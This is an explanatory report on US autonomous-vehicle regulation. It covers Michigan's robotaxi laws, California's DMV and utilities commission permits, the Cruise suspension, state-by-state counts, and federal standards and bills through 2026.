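NHTSA changed its position that September. Its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* included a model state policy that covered public use as well as testing, and asked states to leave the regulation of vehicle performance to the federal government. The agency's 2017 guidance went further and encouraged legislatures to look for old rules that impeded self-driving vehicles. The federal guidance of April 2025 emphasized "regulatory flexibility" and voluntary safety self-assessments, according to Dentons' *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US* (2026). Over 12 years, federal advice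 to the states had moved from discouraging public use to removing obstacles to it.

The agency still had not set a test of driving competence, so a state that followed the newer advice relied on the companies to judge when their cars were ready.

### Michigan

Michigan's first law, signed in December 2013, closely matched what NHTSA had recommended seven months earlier. It allowed testing and banned all other driving in "automatic mode". During a test, someone who could take control immediately had to be in the vehicle. Both that person and the operator needed licenses. The fine for a violation was at most $100, or $250 in a commercial vehicle.

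Supporters of Michigan's act wanted to bring business to the state. Before it, only vehicle manufacturers could get the special test plates, so a supplier or software company had to partner with a manufacturer or test only on private tracks. Some sent their cars to California, Florida or Nevada instead, at an estimated $124,000 per vehicle, according to an analysis of the act for the Michigan Legislature. The act opened testing to these companies. But it also banned every use other than testing, where the law had been unclear, and the state then had to repeal that ban.

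Michigan changed its law three years later, when Governor Rick Snyder signed four bills on December 9, 2016. The bills removed the ban, allowed tests with nobody in the car, made the automated driving system the legal driver and permitted "on-demand automated motor vehicle networks", the statute's term for robotaxi services. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017), supporters argued that the car industry was waiting for such a change. They also cited a forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. That figure included cars that could steer, brake and accelerate with "limited" input from the driver, so it was largely a forecast of driver assistance. Opponents wanted a professional driver to stay in the car during tests.

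#### Did the 2016 acts favor carmakers?

The dispute was about who could run a robotaxi service. Senate Bill 996 created "SAVE projects", in which a company offers driverless rides to the public within boundaries it chooses. Only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" may take part. The manufacturer doesn't need state approval and can start once it has certified that it meets the conditions and notified the state.

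There was good reason to be suspicious of Michigan's legislation. Kirk Steudle, the director of the state's transportation department, told Korosec that General Motors and other carmakers had developed it and taken it to his department and to Senator Mike Kowall, who introduced it (*Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country*, 2016). Bryant Walker Smith wrote in Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills* (2016) that the original draft would have let General Motors, but not Google or Uber, run an on-demand network.

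The legislature then widened the law in two ways. A network may also use cars that a manufacturer has merely "supplied or controlled", so a software company might qualify by working with a carmaker. And a company can count as a manufacturer without a history of selling ordinary cars if it meets three conditions:

- It has built automated vehicles in the United States that meet the federal vehicle standards.
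- It has driven automated vehicles at least 1 million miles on American public roads with a test driver.
- It has $10 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

Steudle said Google and Uber were now comfortable that they could qualify. Google's public position fits that account. The House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) lists Google, Lyft, Ford and General Motors as supporters of the bills in September 2016. Uber is not on the list, and after the signing its spokeswoman still objected to the "anti-tech protectionist elements" of Senate Bill 996, though she said that its companion, Senate Bill 995, resolved many of the problems. Unlike Ford and General Motors, Toyota and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, were neutral on the bill that reserved SAVE projects for manufacturers.

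The final acts favored carmakers, though less than the first draft had. An established manufacturer could start by notifying the state, while a newcomer needed a manufacturer's cars or a million miles of testing. Google already had the miles, so the burden fell on smaller companies. Smith doubted that anyone could say exactly how far the preference went. In his article, written before the final amendments, he pointed out that the bills defined "network" and "participating fleet" by reference to each other. He told Korosec that the language of the final laws was "still a mess".

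The carmakers gained little from the advantage. At the signing, a Ford director thanked the state for helping the company toward the driverless vehicle it planned for 2021, but that vehicle never entered service. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. In October 2026, Waymo began driverless tests in downtown Detroit, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026). Waymo had been part of Google when the carmakers wrote their draft.

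### How long after permission did a service open?

| State | First law | Law allowing an empty car | First driverless service open to the public | Wait after the first law | Wait after the driverless law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | June 2011 | June 2017 | Zoox, Las Vegas, September 2025 | 14 years | 8 years |
| Florida | April 2012 | July 2019 (arguably 2016) | Waymo, Miami, January 2026 | Nearly 14 years | 6½ years |
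| Michigan | December 2013 | December 2016 | None in Detroit by November 2026 | Nearly 13 years so far | Nearly 10 years so far |

Amazon's Zoox began with free rides between a few destinations on and around the Las Vegas Strip. In Miami, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list. A stricter definition of "open to the public" would make both waits longer.

The services in Nevada and Florida opened within about four months of each other, although Nevada had allowed empty cars two years before Florida did. Companies seem to have launched when they had the technology and money, choosing among states that already allowed them. Two openings are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that assuming a fixed lag after legalization is a poor way to forecast when service will start. In Arizona the lag was about three years, because Waymo was already developing its service there.

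Michigan was the first of the three states to allow driverless vehicles, but it has gone the longest without a service using that permission. Its winter is a likely reason. In 2016 supporters of the bills promoted the four-season climate as an attraction because developers could test in every kind of weather. But in November 2026 Waymo and Tesla were only beginning to learn how their cars would handle Detroit's snow and ice, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026).

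The date a state's driverless law takes effect is best treated as the earliest that self-driving vehicles could come into wide use there. If the law still requires a driver in the car, as in New York, a forecast has to include time for the legislature to change it. If the law doesn't require a driver, the forecast should account for weather, demand and the stage each company has reached in a given city.

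### The questions filled in for Michigan

Michigan is a useful model because its answers are scattered across several sections of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code*, and one of them has an expiry date. The table can be adapted to another state by keeping the first column and replacing the other two. The section numbers let other people check the answers.

| Question | Michigan's answer | Section |
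|---|---|---|
| Which text, and how recent? | Vehicle code as of August 2025; check for later amendments | Notes at the foot of each section |
| Who counts as the driver? | The automated driving system, when engaged. In a SAVE project, remote assistance can count too | 257.665(5), 257.665b(4) |
| Must a human be in the vehicle? | No. In tests, a person must be able to monitor the car and take control promptly; if that fails, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition | 257.665(2) |
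| Public use, or only testing? | Public use in on-demand networks. A separate line allows automated vehicles on the road generally, but it sits in a section about testing, and IIHS lists only testing and networks | 257.606b(1), 257.665(4) |
| Who approves, and who can withdraw approval? | Nobody approves a SAVE project; the manufacturer certifies itself and notifies the state. These sections give no procedure for withdrawal | 257.665b(1)–(3) |
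| How much insurance, and for what? | Ordinary no-fault insurance for tests and SAVE fleets; $10 million for a company that qualifies as a manufacturer through its test miles. In a SAVE project, the manufacturer is liable when the system is at fault | 257.665(1), 257.665b(4), 257.2b(12) |
| May cities add rules? | Not for on-demand networks through December 31, 2027. After that the ban lapses unless the legislature extends it, as it did in 2022 | 257.606b(2) |

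## Taking a vehicle through California's permits

A manufacturer needs four approvals to start a robotaxi service in California, while in Michigan it can start one by notifying the state. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission must then approve the service before a driverless car can carry a paying passenger.

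The law that Governor Brown signed in 2012 left the DMV to write the detailed rules. The first rules took effect in September 2014 and covered only testing with a safety driver. Rules for driverless testing and deployment followed in April 2018, but the DMV kept a ban on self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. On April 28, 2026, it lifted that ban and tightened the requirements for every company, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

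### The three DMV permits

The details below come from the two sets of rules the California DMV adopted, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The deployment column describes a vehicle that needs no driver.

| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-road miles needed first, light vehicle | None | 50,000 with a safety driver | 50,000 more, driverless |
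| The same, heavy vehicle | None | 500,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 more, driverless |
| Passengers from the public | Light vehicles only, free | Light vehicles only, free | May pay, if the Public Utilities Commission agrees |
| Basic fee | $3,600 | $3,600 | $3,275 |
| How long the permit lasts | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | Until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

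An applicant first tests the car off public roads, in controlled conditions that imitate those in which it will drive. To get the first permit, the applicant must then show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, and vouch for each safety driver. Anyone convicted of drunk driving in the past ten years cannot be a safety driver.

The 50,000 miles required for the driverless permit must cover all the intended operating conditions, so a company can't qualify for city streets by driving only on freeways. The company must notify the local authorities but doesn't need their consent. It must also give police and fire crews a phone line that its staff answer within 30 seconds.

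These distances are short for a company with a working fleet. If ten cars each drive 100 miles a day, they need

50,000 ÷ (10 × 100) = 50 days

for each testing phase. The mileage minimums alone would therefore hold a company back by little more than three months, and 50,000 miles is also far too few to show statistically that a car is safe.

Before the DMV allows deployment, a company's testing must satisfy the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of a crash, injury or death. The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so the department must use its own judgment. It must tell a company within 10 business days whether its application for a testing permit is complete, but the testing rules set no deadline for the full review that follows.

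A company with a deployment permit must ask the DMV to amend it before making any of seven kinds of change, including adding a new area, road type or vehicle model, or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A light vehicle then needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Projections of fleet growth in California should count these amendments as well as the first permits.

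### What goes into a safety case

The 2026 rules require a safety case at every stage, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Suppose a company claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The safety case would divide that claim into smaller ones (the sensors detect her in time, the software predicts her path, the brakes respond) and give the test results that support each.

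The DMV lists 14 subjects for the company to address, including cybersecurity, maintenance and misuse by passengers. For a driverless car, the company must also explain when the car contacts a remote agent for help and report the average and longest delays on the link between them.

Federal regulators have only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, and Covington notes that these tend to be general descriptions of the product. California's requirement is stricter, but it asks only for a description of how the evidence supports the argument. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". The DMV does not prescribe a single engineering standard, so each company names the ones it used. A reviewer can find a missing step in such a description, but to check the test results behind it, the DMV has to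 request more data or bring in outside experts, as the rules allow.

### The reports that replaced disengagement counts

Under the old rules, companies reported every disengagement in testing, including the times when a safety driver took over just to be careful. The California DMV dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing on public roads now report:

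- **System failures:** a safety driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations:** a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and could not continue until a person retrieved it or drove it.
- **Hard braking:** on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, the car braked at more than about half the acceleration of gravity and lost at least 7 miles per hour.
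- **Miles:** the distance each vehicle drove itself.
- **Crashes:** copies of the reports that the company files with NHTSA.

These reports are due monthly, except for the crash reports. Companies in deployment report miles and immobilizations every quarter and do not have to report hard braking regularly.

Whether a vehicle was immobilized is hard to dispute, and outsiders can use the reported mileage to calculate a rate. Companies have more discretion over what to report as a system failure. If the software works as its engineers built it but chooses the wrong lane, the company has to decide whether that was a malfunction. None of the reports includes how often cars ask remote agents for help, so the figure that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey will stay private.

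### Permission to charge passengers

The Public Utilities Commission licenses companies that carry passengers for hire, so a company that has the DMV's permission to drive its car on public roads also needs the commission's permission to collect fares. The commission set up pilot programs without fares in 2018 and added rules for paid service in 2020, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

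To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan explains, for example, how a blind customer will find the right car and what the company will do if someone outside threatens the passengers. The members of the California Public Utilities Commission voted on Waymo's first request, but their staff can approve later changes to the plan.

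Waymo requested the largest of these changes on January 28, 2026, asking to serve more of northern and southern California and to add a new vehicle, the Ojai. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, including groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's transit agency protested because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and that robotaxis would take business from the taxis it regulates. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether the service could operate in their areas.

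On August 14 the staff approved the request and set those objections aside, because they had to decide only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. They referred objections about road safety to the DMV, and those about competition and local control to a separate rulemaking. A transit planner worried about a blocked trolley line therefore has to take the problem to the DMV, whose rules give local authorities notice of a deployment but no power to veto it.

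The decision brought Waymo's approved territory to 18 counties, according to KTVU's *Waymo receives approval to expand services across the Bay Area, California*. Fox Business' *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* reported that the company gave no timetable for opening them.

### Waymo's path, with dates

Waymo took almost nine years to get from its first California test permit to permission for paid driverless rides.

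| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit to test with a safety driver | September 2014 | – |
| DMV permit for driverless testing | October 2018 | 49 |
| DMV permit for deployment with a safety driver | September 2021 | 35 |
| DMV approval for driverless deployment | November 2022 | 14 |
| Public Utilities Commission approval for paid driverless rides | August 2023 | 9 |
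| Service open to anyone in San Francisco | June 2024 | 10 |

The permits account for only part of this time. For the first three and a half years the state had no procedure for approving driverless tests, but Waymo did not run cars without test drivers even in Arizona until 2017. It did not send a car through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel until March 2022, more than three years after it received its driverless test permit, although the permit at first covered only a group of towns to the south.

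The clearest example of a company waiting on officials came at the end of the permit process, when the Public Utilities Commission took eight months to approve a request from Waymo. The company applied on December 12, 2022, and the commissioners approved the request on August 10, 2023. San Francisco officials had objected that robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency crews.

### How Cruise lost its permits

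Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, won approval for paid driverless rides across San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. The following week one of its cars collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its active fleet.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, the usual way to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had not recognized that she was underneath.

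Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the department, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Lawyers the company hired to investigate later found that its staff had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had relied on it to show what happened instead of explaining it themselves.

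On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, and the order did not apply elsewhere, but within two days the company had stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. It had not regained its driverless permits in California when General Motors stopped funding it that December.

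The crash alone might have led California to suspend Cruise's permits for a while. But Cruise also left the dragging out of its account, which gave officials a reason to doubt everything else it had told them. That doubt is particularly damaging under rules that depend heavily on companies' own certifications.

The 2026 rules keep misrepresentation as a ground for immediate suspension. They also let the DMV order lesser restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours, fewer types of road or a requirement to have a person in the car. The DMV had to ask Cruise to accept such a limit in August 2023, but it can now impose one, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the DMV lifts it only once it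 is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

### Heavy trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

The new permits for heavy vehicles are mainly for freight. Before deploying driverless trucks, a developer must log a million test miles, 200,000 of them in California. The rules still exclude household movers, oversize loads and tankers carrying bulk liquids. Trucks must also stay off local streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the street is on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. Public agencies and universities may run driverless buses with up to 15 seats.

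Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV and other state agencies on August 5, 2026. It asked the Alameda County Superior Court to rescind the rules, according to NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026). The case is about procedure. California requires a fuller economic study for regulations with large effects, and the Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV avoided one by using a process meant for changes worth less than $50 million in the first year. They also object to the DMV's estimate that driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs. In their complaint, quoted by the Missoula Current, they warn that the trucks could "eventually" eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers.

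Both job figures may be defensible if they describe different periods. Ten trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would need 100 days to complete each 500,000-mile phase, and the DMV must also review the applications. Few driverless trucks could be carrying paid freight within a year of the rules, so a first-year estimate of no lost jobs is believable, but it doesn't cover the following decade. The union's argument about money may be stronger. It expects truck developers to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to enter the California market, and even a fraction of that in the first year could exceed the $50 million threshold.

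NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported on the suit the day it was filed, before the state had answered in court. Governor Gavin Newsom had defended the DMV's authority three years earlier, when he vetoed a bill to block driverless heavy vehicles. He said the 2012 law already gave the state enough power to regulate them, as Fredly reported. His argument addresses the view that the legislature should decide, but not the union's complaint about the missing study. A forecast for driverless freight in California should allow for the possibility that the court orders the DMV to do that study.

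### Do the permits delay service?

*Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion article from the R Street Institute, calls the state's government "notorious" for slow permits but says the commission acted "fairly rapidly by state bureaucratic standards" on Waymo's 2026 expansion.

Comparisons with other states suggest that California's permits have delayed Waymo only modestly. Waymo took 27 months in San Francisco to get from its first trip with nobody at the wheel to a service open to everyone, and 35 months in the Phoenix area, where it needed no comparable series of permits. San Francisco came second, however, so Waymo's earlier experience may have offset some delay from the permits. San Diego and Tampa are a closer comparison, because Waymo prepared to open in both cities during the same months of 2026. Florida requires no permit for the car, yet the two cities opened to the public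 at about the same time. Waymo had planned to welcome its first San Diego riders in "mid-2026", according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, so waiting until August for approval may have delayed it by some weeks.

Other companies may find the permits a bigger obstacle. In August 2026, Waymo provided all of California's paid robotaxi rides, according to The Road to Autonomy's newsletter article *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. A company that can start in Texas or Florida without a safety case, as Tesla did, has good reason to leave California until later. The old rules certainly delayed trucks by banning them outright. Many California developers had to test their largest trucks in states such as Texas, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas.

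The Cruise case only partly supports the argument for stages. Cruise had passed every stage, and its car still dragged a pedestrian less than two months after the final approval, so the permits did not screen out the fault. They were useful afterward because California officials could suspend them and take the cars off the road in a day, whereas Florida's officials would have had no such permit to suspend.

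For Waymo's expansions within California, the commission's approval came seven weeks after the DMV's for Los Angeles in 2024, nine weeks after for San José in 2025, and nearly nine months after for the 2026 expansion, though Waymo took more than two of those months to file its request. A planner in a county without approval could reasonably allow two to nine months for this step, in addition to the time for the test miles and the DMV's review.

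## Adding up the states, and the federal rules above them

A company that wants to run driverless cars nationwide has to satisfy 51 sets of rules, one for each state and one for the District of Columbia. The count below comes from the July 2026 edition of the IIHS table summarizing these rules, and the population shares are based on the 2020 census.

| What the rules allow | Number | Share of US population | Where |
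|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 25 | 56% | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia |
| Deployment of some kinds only | 3 | 7% | Louisiana, Michigan, Virginia |
| Testing only | 9 | 17% | District of Columbia, Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Vermont, Washington |
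| No specific law | 14 | 20% | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

Michigan permits robotaxi networks, so it belongs with the 25 in a forecast about robotaxis. That makes 26 states with 59 percent of the population. Louisiana's law covers only commercial motor vehicles, mainly trucks and buses. Virginia's covers a pilot program for truck-mounted attenuators, trucks with a crash cushion on the back that shield road crews from traffic. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* also counts 26 states that allow full deployment, as of April 2026.

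The states within a group still differ. Arkansas requires a licensed driver in the vehicle for the first six months of a program. Kansas requires one for the first 12 months, except in vehicles without manual controls. Colorado's rules don't address the question, and Waymo has entered Denver. Among the places that allow only testing, Maine, Ohio and Washington State let a company test without a licensed driver aboard, while Massachusetts, New York and three others do not.

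Most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, so the July count should still be close in December. Changes since July are most likely where lawmakers meet for most of the year, as in Massachusetts, New Jersey, Ohio and the District of Columbia, so those rows are worth checking first.

### What "no law" means

In the 14 states with no specific law, the legislature has neither permitted nor banned self-driving vehicles. The general motor vehicle code still applies, though the IIHS table doesn't cover it. A test with a licensed person at the wheel is usually easy to fit within that code, because the person can be responsible for every duty it gives a driver. Michigan's carmakers tested this way before 2013.

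An empty car is a harder legal case. If the code requires a driver to hold a license, or to stay and help after a crash, a prosecutor could argue that the empty car breaks the law, and the company might have to win in court. A blank row in the table therefore means legal risk, which companies have little reason to take while 26 other states already allow these cars.

### Arizona and Texas

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, opened the state to driverless cars by executive order. His first order, in 2015, encouraged testing. A second, in March 2018, let companies run cars with nobody aboard if they told the state in writing that the cars could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo opened its Phoenix service under those orders in October 2020, and the legislature didn't pass a statute on driverless cars until 2021. According to IIHS, Arizona now requires no licensed driver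 and no more insurance than for an ordinary car. Officials could still intervene under the light rules, and Ducey suspended Uber's testing within days of the death in Tempe.

Texas started with similarly light rules and has since tightened them. A 2017 law let a car drive with nobody aboard if it could obey traffic law, met federal vehicle standards, carried a recording device, and was registered and insured. No agency had to approve the car, and cities could not add rules. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. That requirement took effect in May 2026, almost a year after Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin.

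A company in Texas still vouches for its own vehicles and does not have to complete the test miles that California requires. But the department can now suspend or revoke an authorization, which Florida officials still cannot do. The IIHS table doesn't show this change because it has no column for who can withdraw permission.

### Where the public still cannot ride

New York and Massachusetts allow tests only with a licensed driver in the vehicle. New York requires $5 million of liability coverage for each vehicle, and Massachusetts requires several policies, including $10 million of umbrella coverage. Together the two states have about 27 million people, and New York City is the country's largest market for taxi rides.

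Washington, D.C., may change sooner. Councilmember Charles Allen has proposed a bill that would create permits for commercial service, and a council committee held a hearing on it on July 13, 2026. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the bill would also cap the number of vehicles and tax each mile they drive. The revenue would be split between the regional transit agency and a fund to support workers.

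The hearing brought out most of the arguments that other legislatures will hear:

- **Labor:** Some witnesses feared that ride-hailing drivers would lose work. The worker fund is the bill's answer to them.
- **The city:** Allen wants the District to be a "second mover" that learns from other places. Other witnesses pointed out that electric robotaxis pay no gas tax, so a mileage tax would help to replace that revenue.
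- **Disabled people:** Some supported the bill because ride-hailing drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs. Others warned that a robotaxi service would be as hard to use as ride-hailing is now unless the law explicitly requires access for people with a range of disabilities.
- **Industry:** Companies generally supported the permits but objected to the caps and the tax. Uber and Lyft also wanted explicit permission to mix driverless cars with human drivers on their networks. Waymo and Tesla saw no need for that.

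The objection to the tax has some merit. If the District taxed empty miles at the same rate, a company with Waymo's record in California, where nearly half of the miles are empty, would pay tax on almost two miles for every mile a customer rode. That would give it a reason to cut empty driving, which a transit planner might welcome, but it would also raise fares. The cap affects a forecast more directly, because a fleet cannot grow beyond it, whatever the demand.

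By the end of July, the bill had received a hearing but no further action. Bills lapse if the Council does not pass them by the end of its two-year session, at the turn of the year. After the Council passes a bill and the mayor signs it, Congress still has a period to review it.

### Does permissive law bring early service?

If light rules brought early service, Nevada should have been first, but Phoenix had a public driverless service five years before Las Vegas did.

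Another test is how far Waymo's cars have driven with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo publishes these "rider-only" miles for each city, and they totaled 220.6 million by the end of March 2026.

| Area | State's approach | Rider-only miles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Company vouches for its own cars | 80.6 million | 37% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | A permit for each stage | 67.1 million | 30% |
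| Los Angeles | A permit for each stage | 51.8 million | 23% |
| Austin | No approval needed until 2026 | 15.8 million | 7% |
| Atlanta | No approval needed | 5.4 million | 2% |

California had 118.9 million miles, or 54 percent, even though its rules are the strictest of the four states. Waymo has its headquarters near San Francisco, and the state has two very large markets for rides. These probably mattered more to the company than the cost of the permits.

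Mileage doesn't show how early a service began. Phoenix had a service open to everyone more than three years before San Francisco did. Light rules may have helped Waymo choose Phoenix for its first service, but Nevada's experience suggests that light rules alone were not enough.

All of these miles also come from one company, which had the money and the test record to get through California's process. Tesla runs cars without a safety monitor only in Texas and Florida, so newer companies may come to permissive states first, even if those states don't get the largest service.

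### Federal standards written for a driver

A state's permission is not enough if the vehicle breaks a federal standard. The brake standard for cars and light trucks, for example, requires a foot pedal and a parking brake with a hand or foot control, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo avoids the problem by keeping the steering wheel and pedals in its cars. Zoox and Tesla have built vehicles without them and have dealt with the standards in different ways.

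#### Zoox's exemption

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption it had requested, which allows the company to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. In its formal notice, NHTSA waived parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass, and two kinds of occupant crash protection. It granted the exemption on the legal ground that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

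The notice also sets an unusual condition, under which NHTSA will issue Zoox "Operational Authorizations" that the agency may expand as the driving system matures. This gives federal officials a say in how the cars are used, a role closer to the California DMV's.

The exemption did not replace state approval. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox was still working with Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides. The company said it would start charging for its previously free rides in Las Vegas on August 10, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*.

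The limit of 2,500 vehicles, which WardsAuto notes applies to a yearlong period, is in the federal statute, so only Congress can raise it. It is generous for a company that is just starting, but a manufacturer that wanted to build 100,000 such vehicles would need

100,000 ÷ 2,500 = 40 years

and would have to keep renewing its exemption. Nobody can forecast wide use of cars without steering wheels on the basis of exemptions alone.

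#### Tesla's self-certification

Tesla certified that its Cybercab already meets every standard that applies to it, rather than seeking an exemption, and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles. Investigators are examining how much Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards don't apply to a car without controls.

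When it announced the inquiry, NHTSA said it was rewriting the standards but that the existing ones "remain in force" until it finishes. The agency sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered them, but the version it made public contains no information, Rivers (2026) reported on November 6 in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, no federal limit applies to the number of Cybercabs. If it rejects that reading, Tesla might have to recall the cars or seek an exemption, which would let it add only 2,500 a year. One of NHTSA's July changes would help Tesla in that case, because it lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles a company has already built.

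#### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA could make this dispute irrelevant by changing the standards. In March 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a gear-position display in vehicles without manual controls (Federal Register, 2026). On June 26 it proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in them too.

Under the brake proposal, a car without controls would have to stop within the same distance as any other car. Engineers now measure that distance from when a foot presses the pedal. For a driverless car, they would measure it from when the system sends the electronic command to brake. Equipment on board would have to control the brakes, so a company could not rely only on signals from outside. The brake warning light, which the driver must now be able to see, would have to be visible from every seat.

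NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced only the start of the process of removing the pedal requirement, although the Eno Center's update describes the requirement as already removed. NHTSA (2026) later extended the public comment period to August 26, and in September the agency still hoped to finish its updates "in the coming months".

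NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes revising its standards. As of July, it had proposed changes to only three of the eight standards that it waived in part for Zoox (defrosting, wipers and brakes) and announced plans to change four more. It had not listed the eighth, on window glass, for revision.

None of these revisions would add a test of how well a car drives. NHTSA had proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, in which companies would report more about their driving systems in return for possible exemptions. It withdrew the proposal on June 26, the day it proposed the brake change, because it expected few companies to join. Carmakers had complained that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits, while the National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory.

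NHTSA is now funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, responded that the consortium should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. If the work takes the full three years, it will end in 2029, and the agency will probably still have to turn the results into a regulation.

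### What Congress has and has not passed

Congress has tried to write a national law for self-driving cars since 2017. That September the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act, which would have overridden state rules on how the vehicles perform and gradually raised the exemption limit to 100,000 vehicles a year. A companion bill, the AV START Act, cleared a Senate committee but never got a vote in the full Senate, where several Democrats thought its safety provisions were too weak. Both bills expired at the end of 2018. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell introduced similar legislation in 2020 and 2021, which also failed.

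Their newest attempt, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require a safety case for each automated driving system. It would also let manufacturers leave out the steering wheel, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected the two parties to agree on a law eventually.

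Trucks did better with the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill that includes the first federal framework for self-driving trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's contents, but its headline is wrong to say the House passed it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill on May 22 by 62 votes to 2, but the full House had neither debated nor voted on it by November 6, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026).

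Congress instead extended the existing transport law until December 11, 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The extension keeps federal road and transit programs running but does nothing for self-driving vehicles.

| Measure | Last known step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 | Passed the House only | Expired at the end of 2018 |
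| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Subcommittee vote, February 10 | Expires with this Congress on January 3, 2027, unless enacted |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Committee vote, May 22 | The same |
| Brake standard without a pedal | Comments closed August 26 | NHTSA must issue a final rule |
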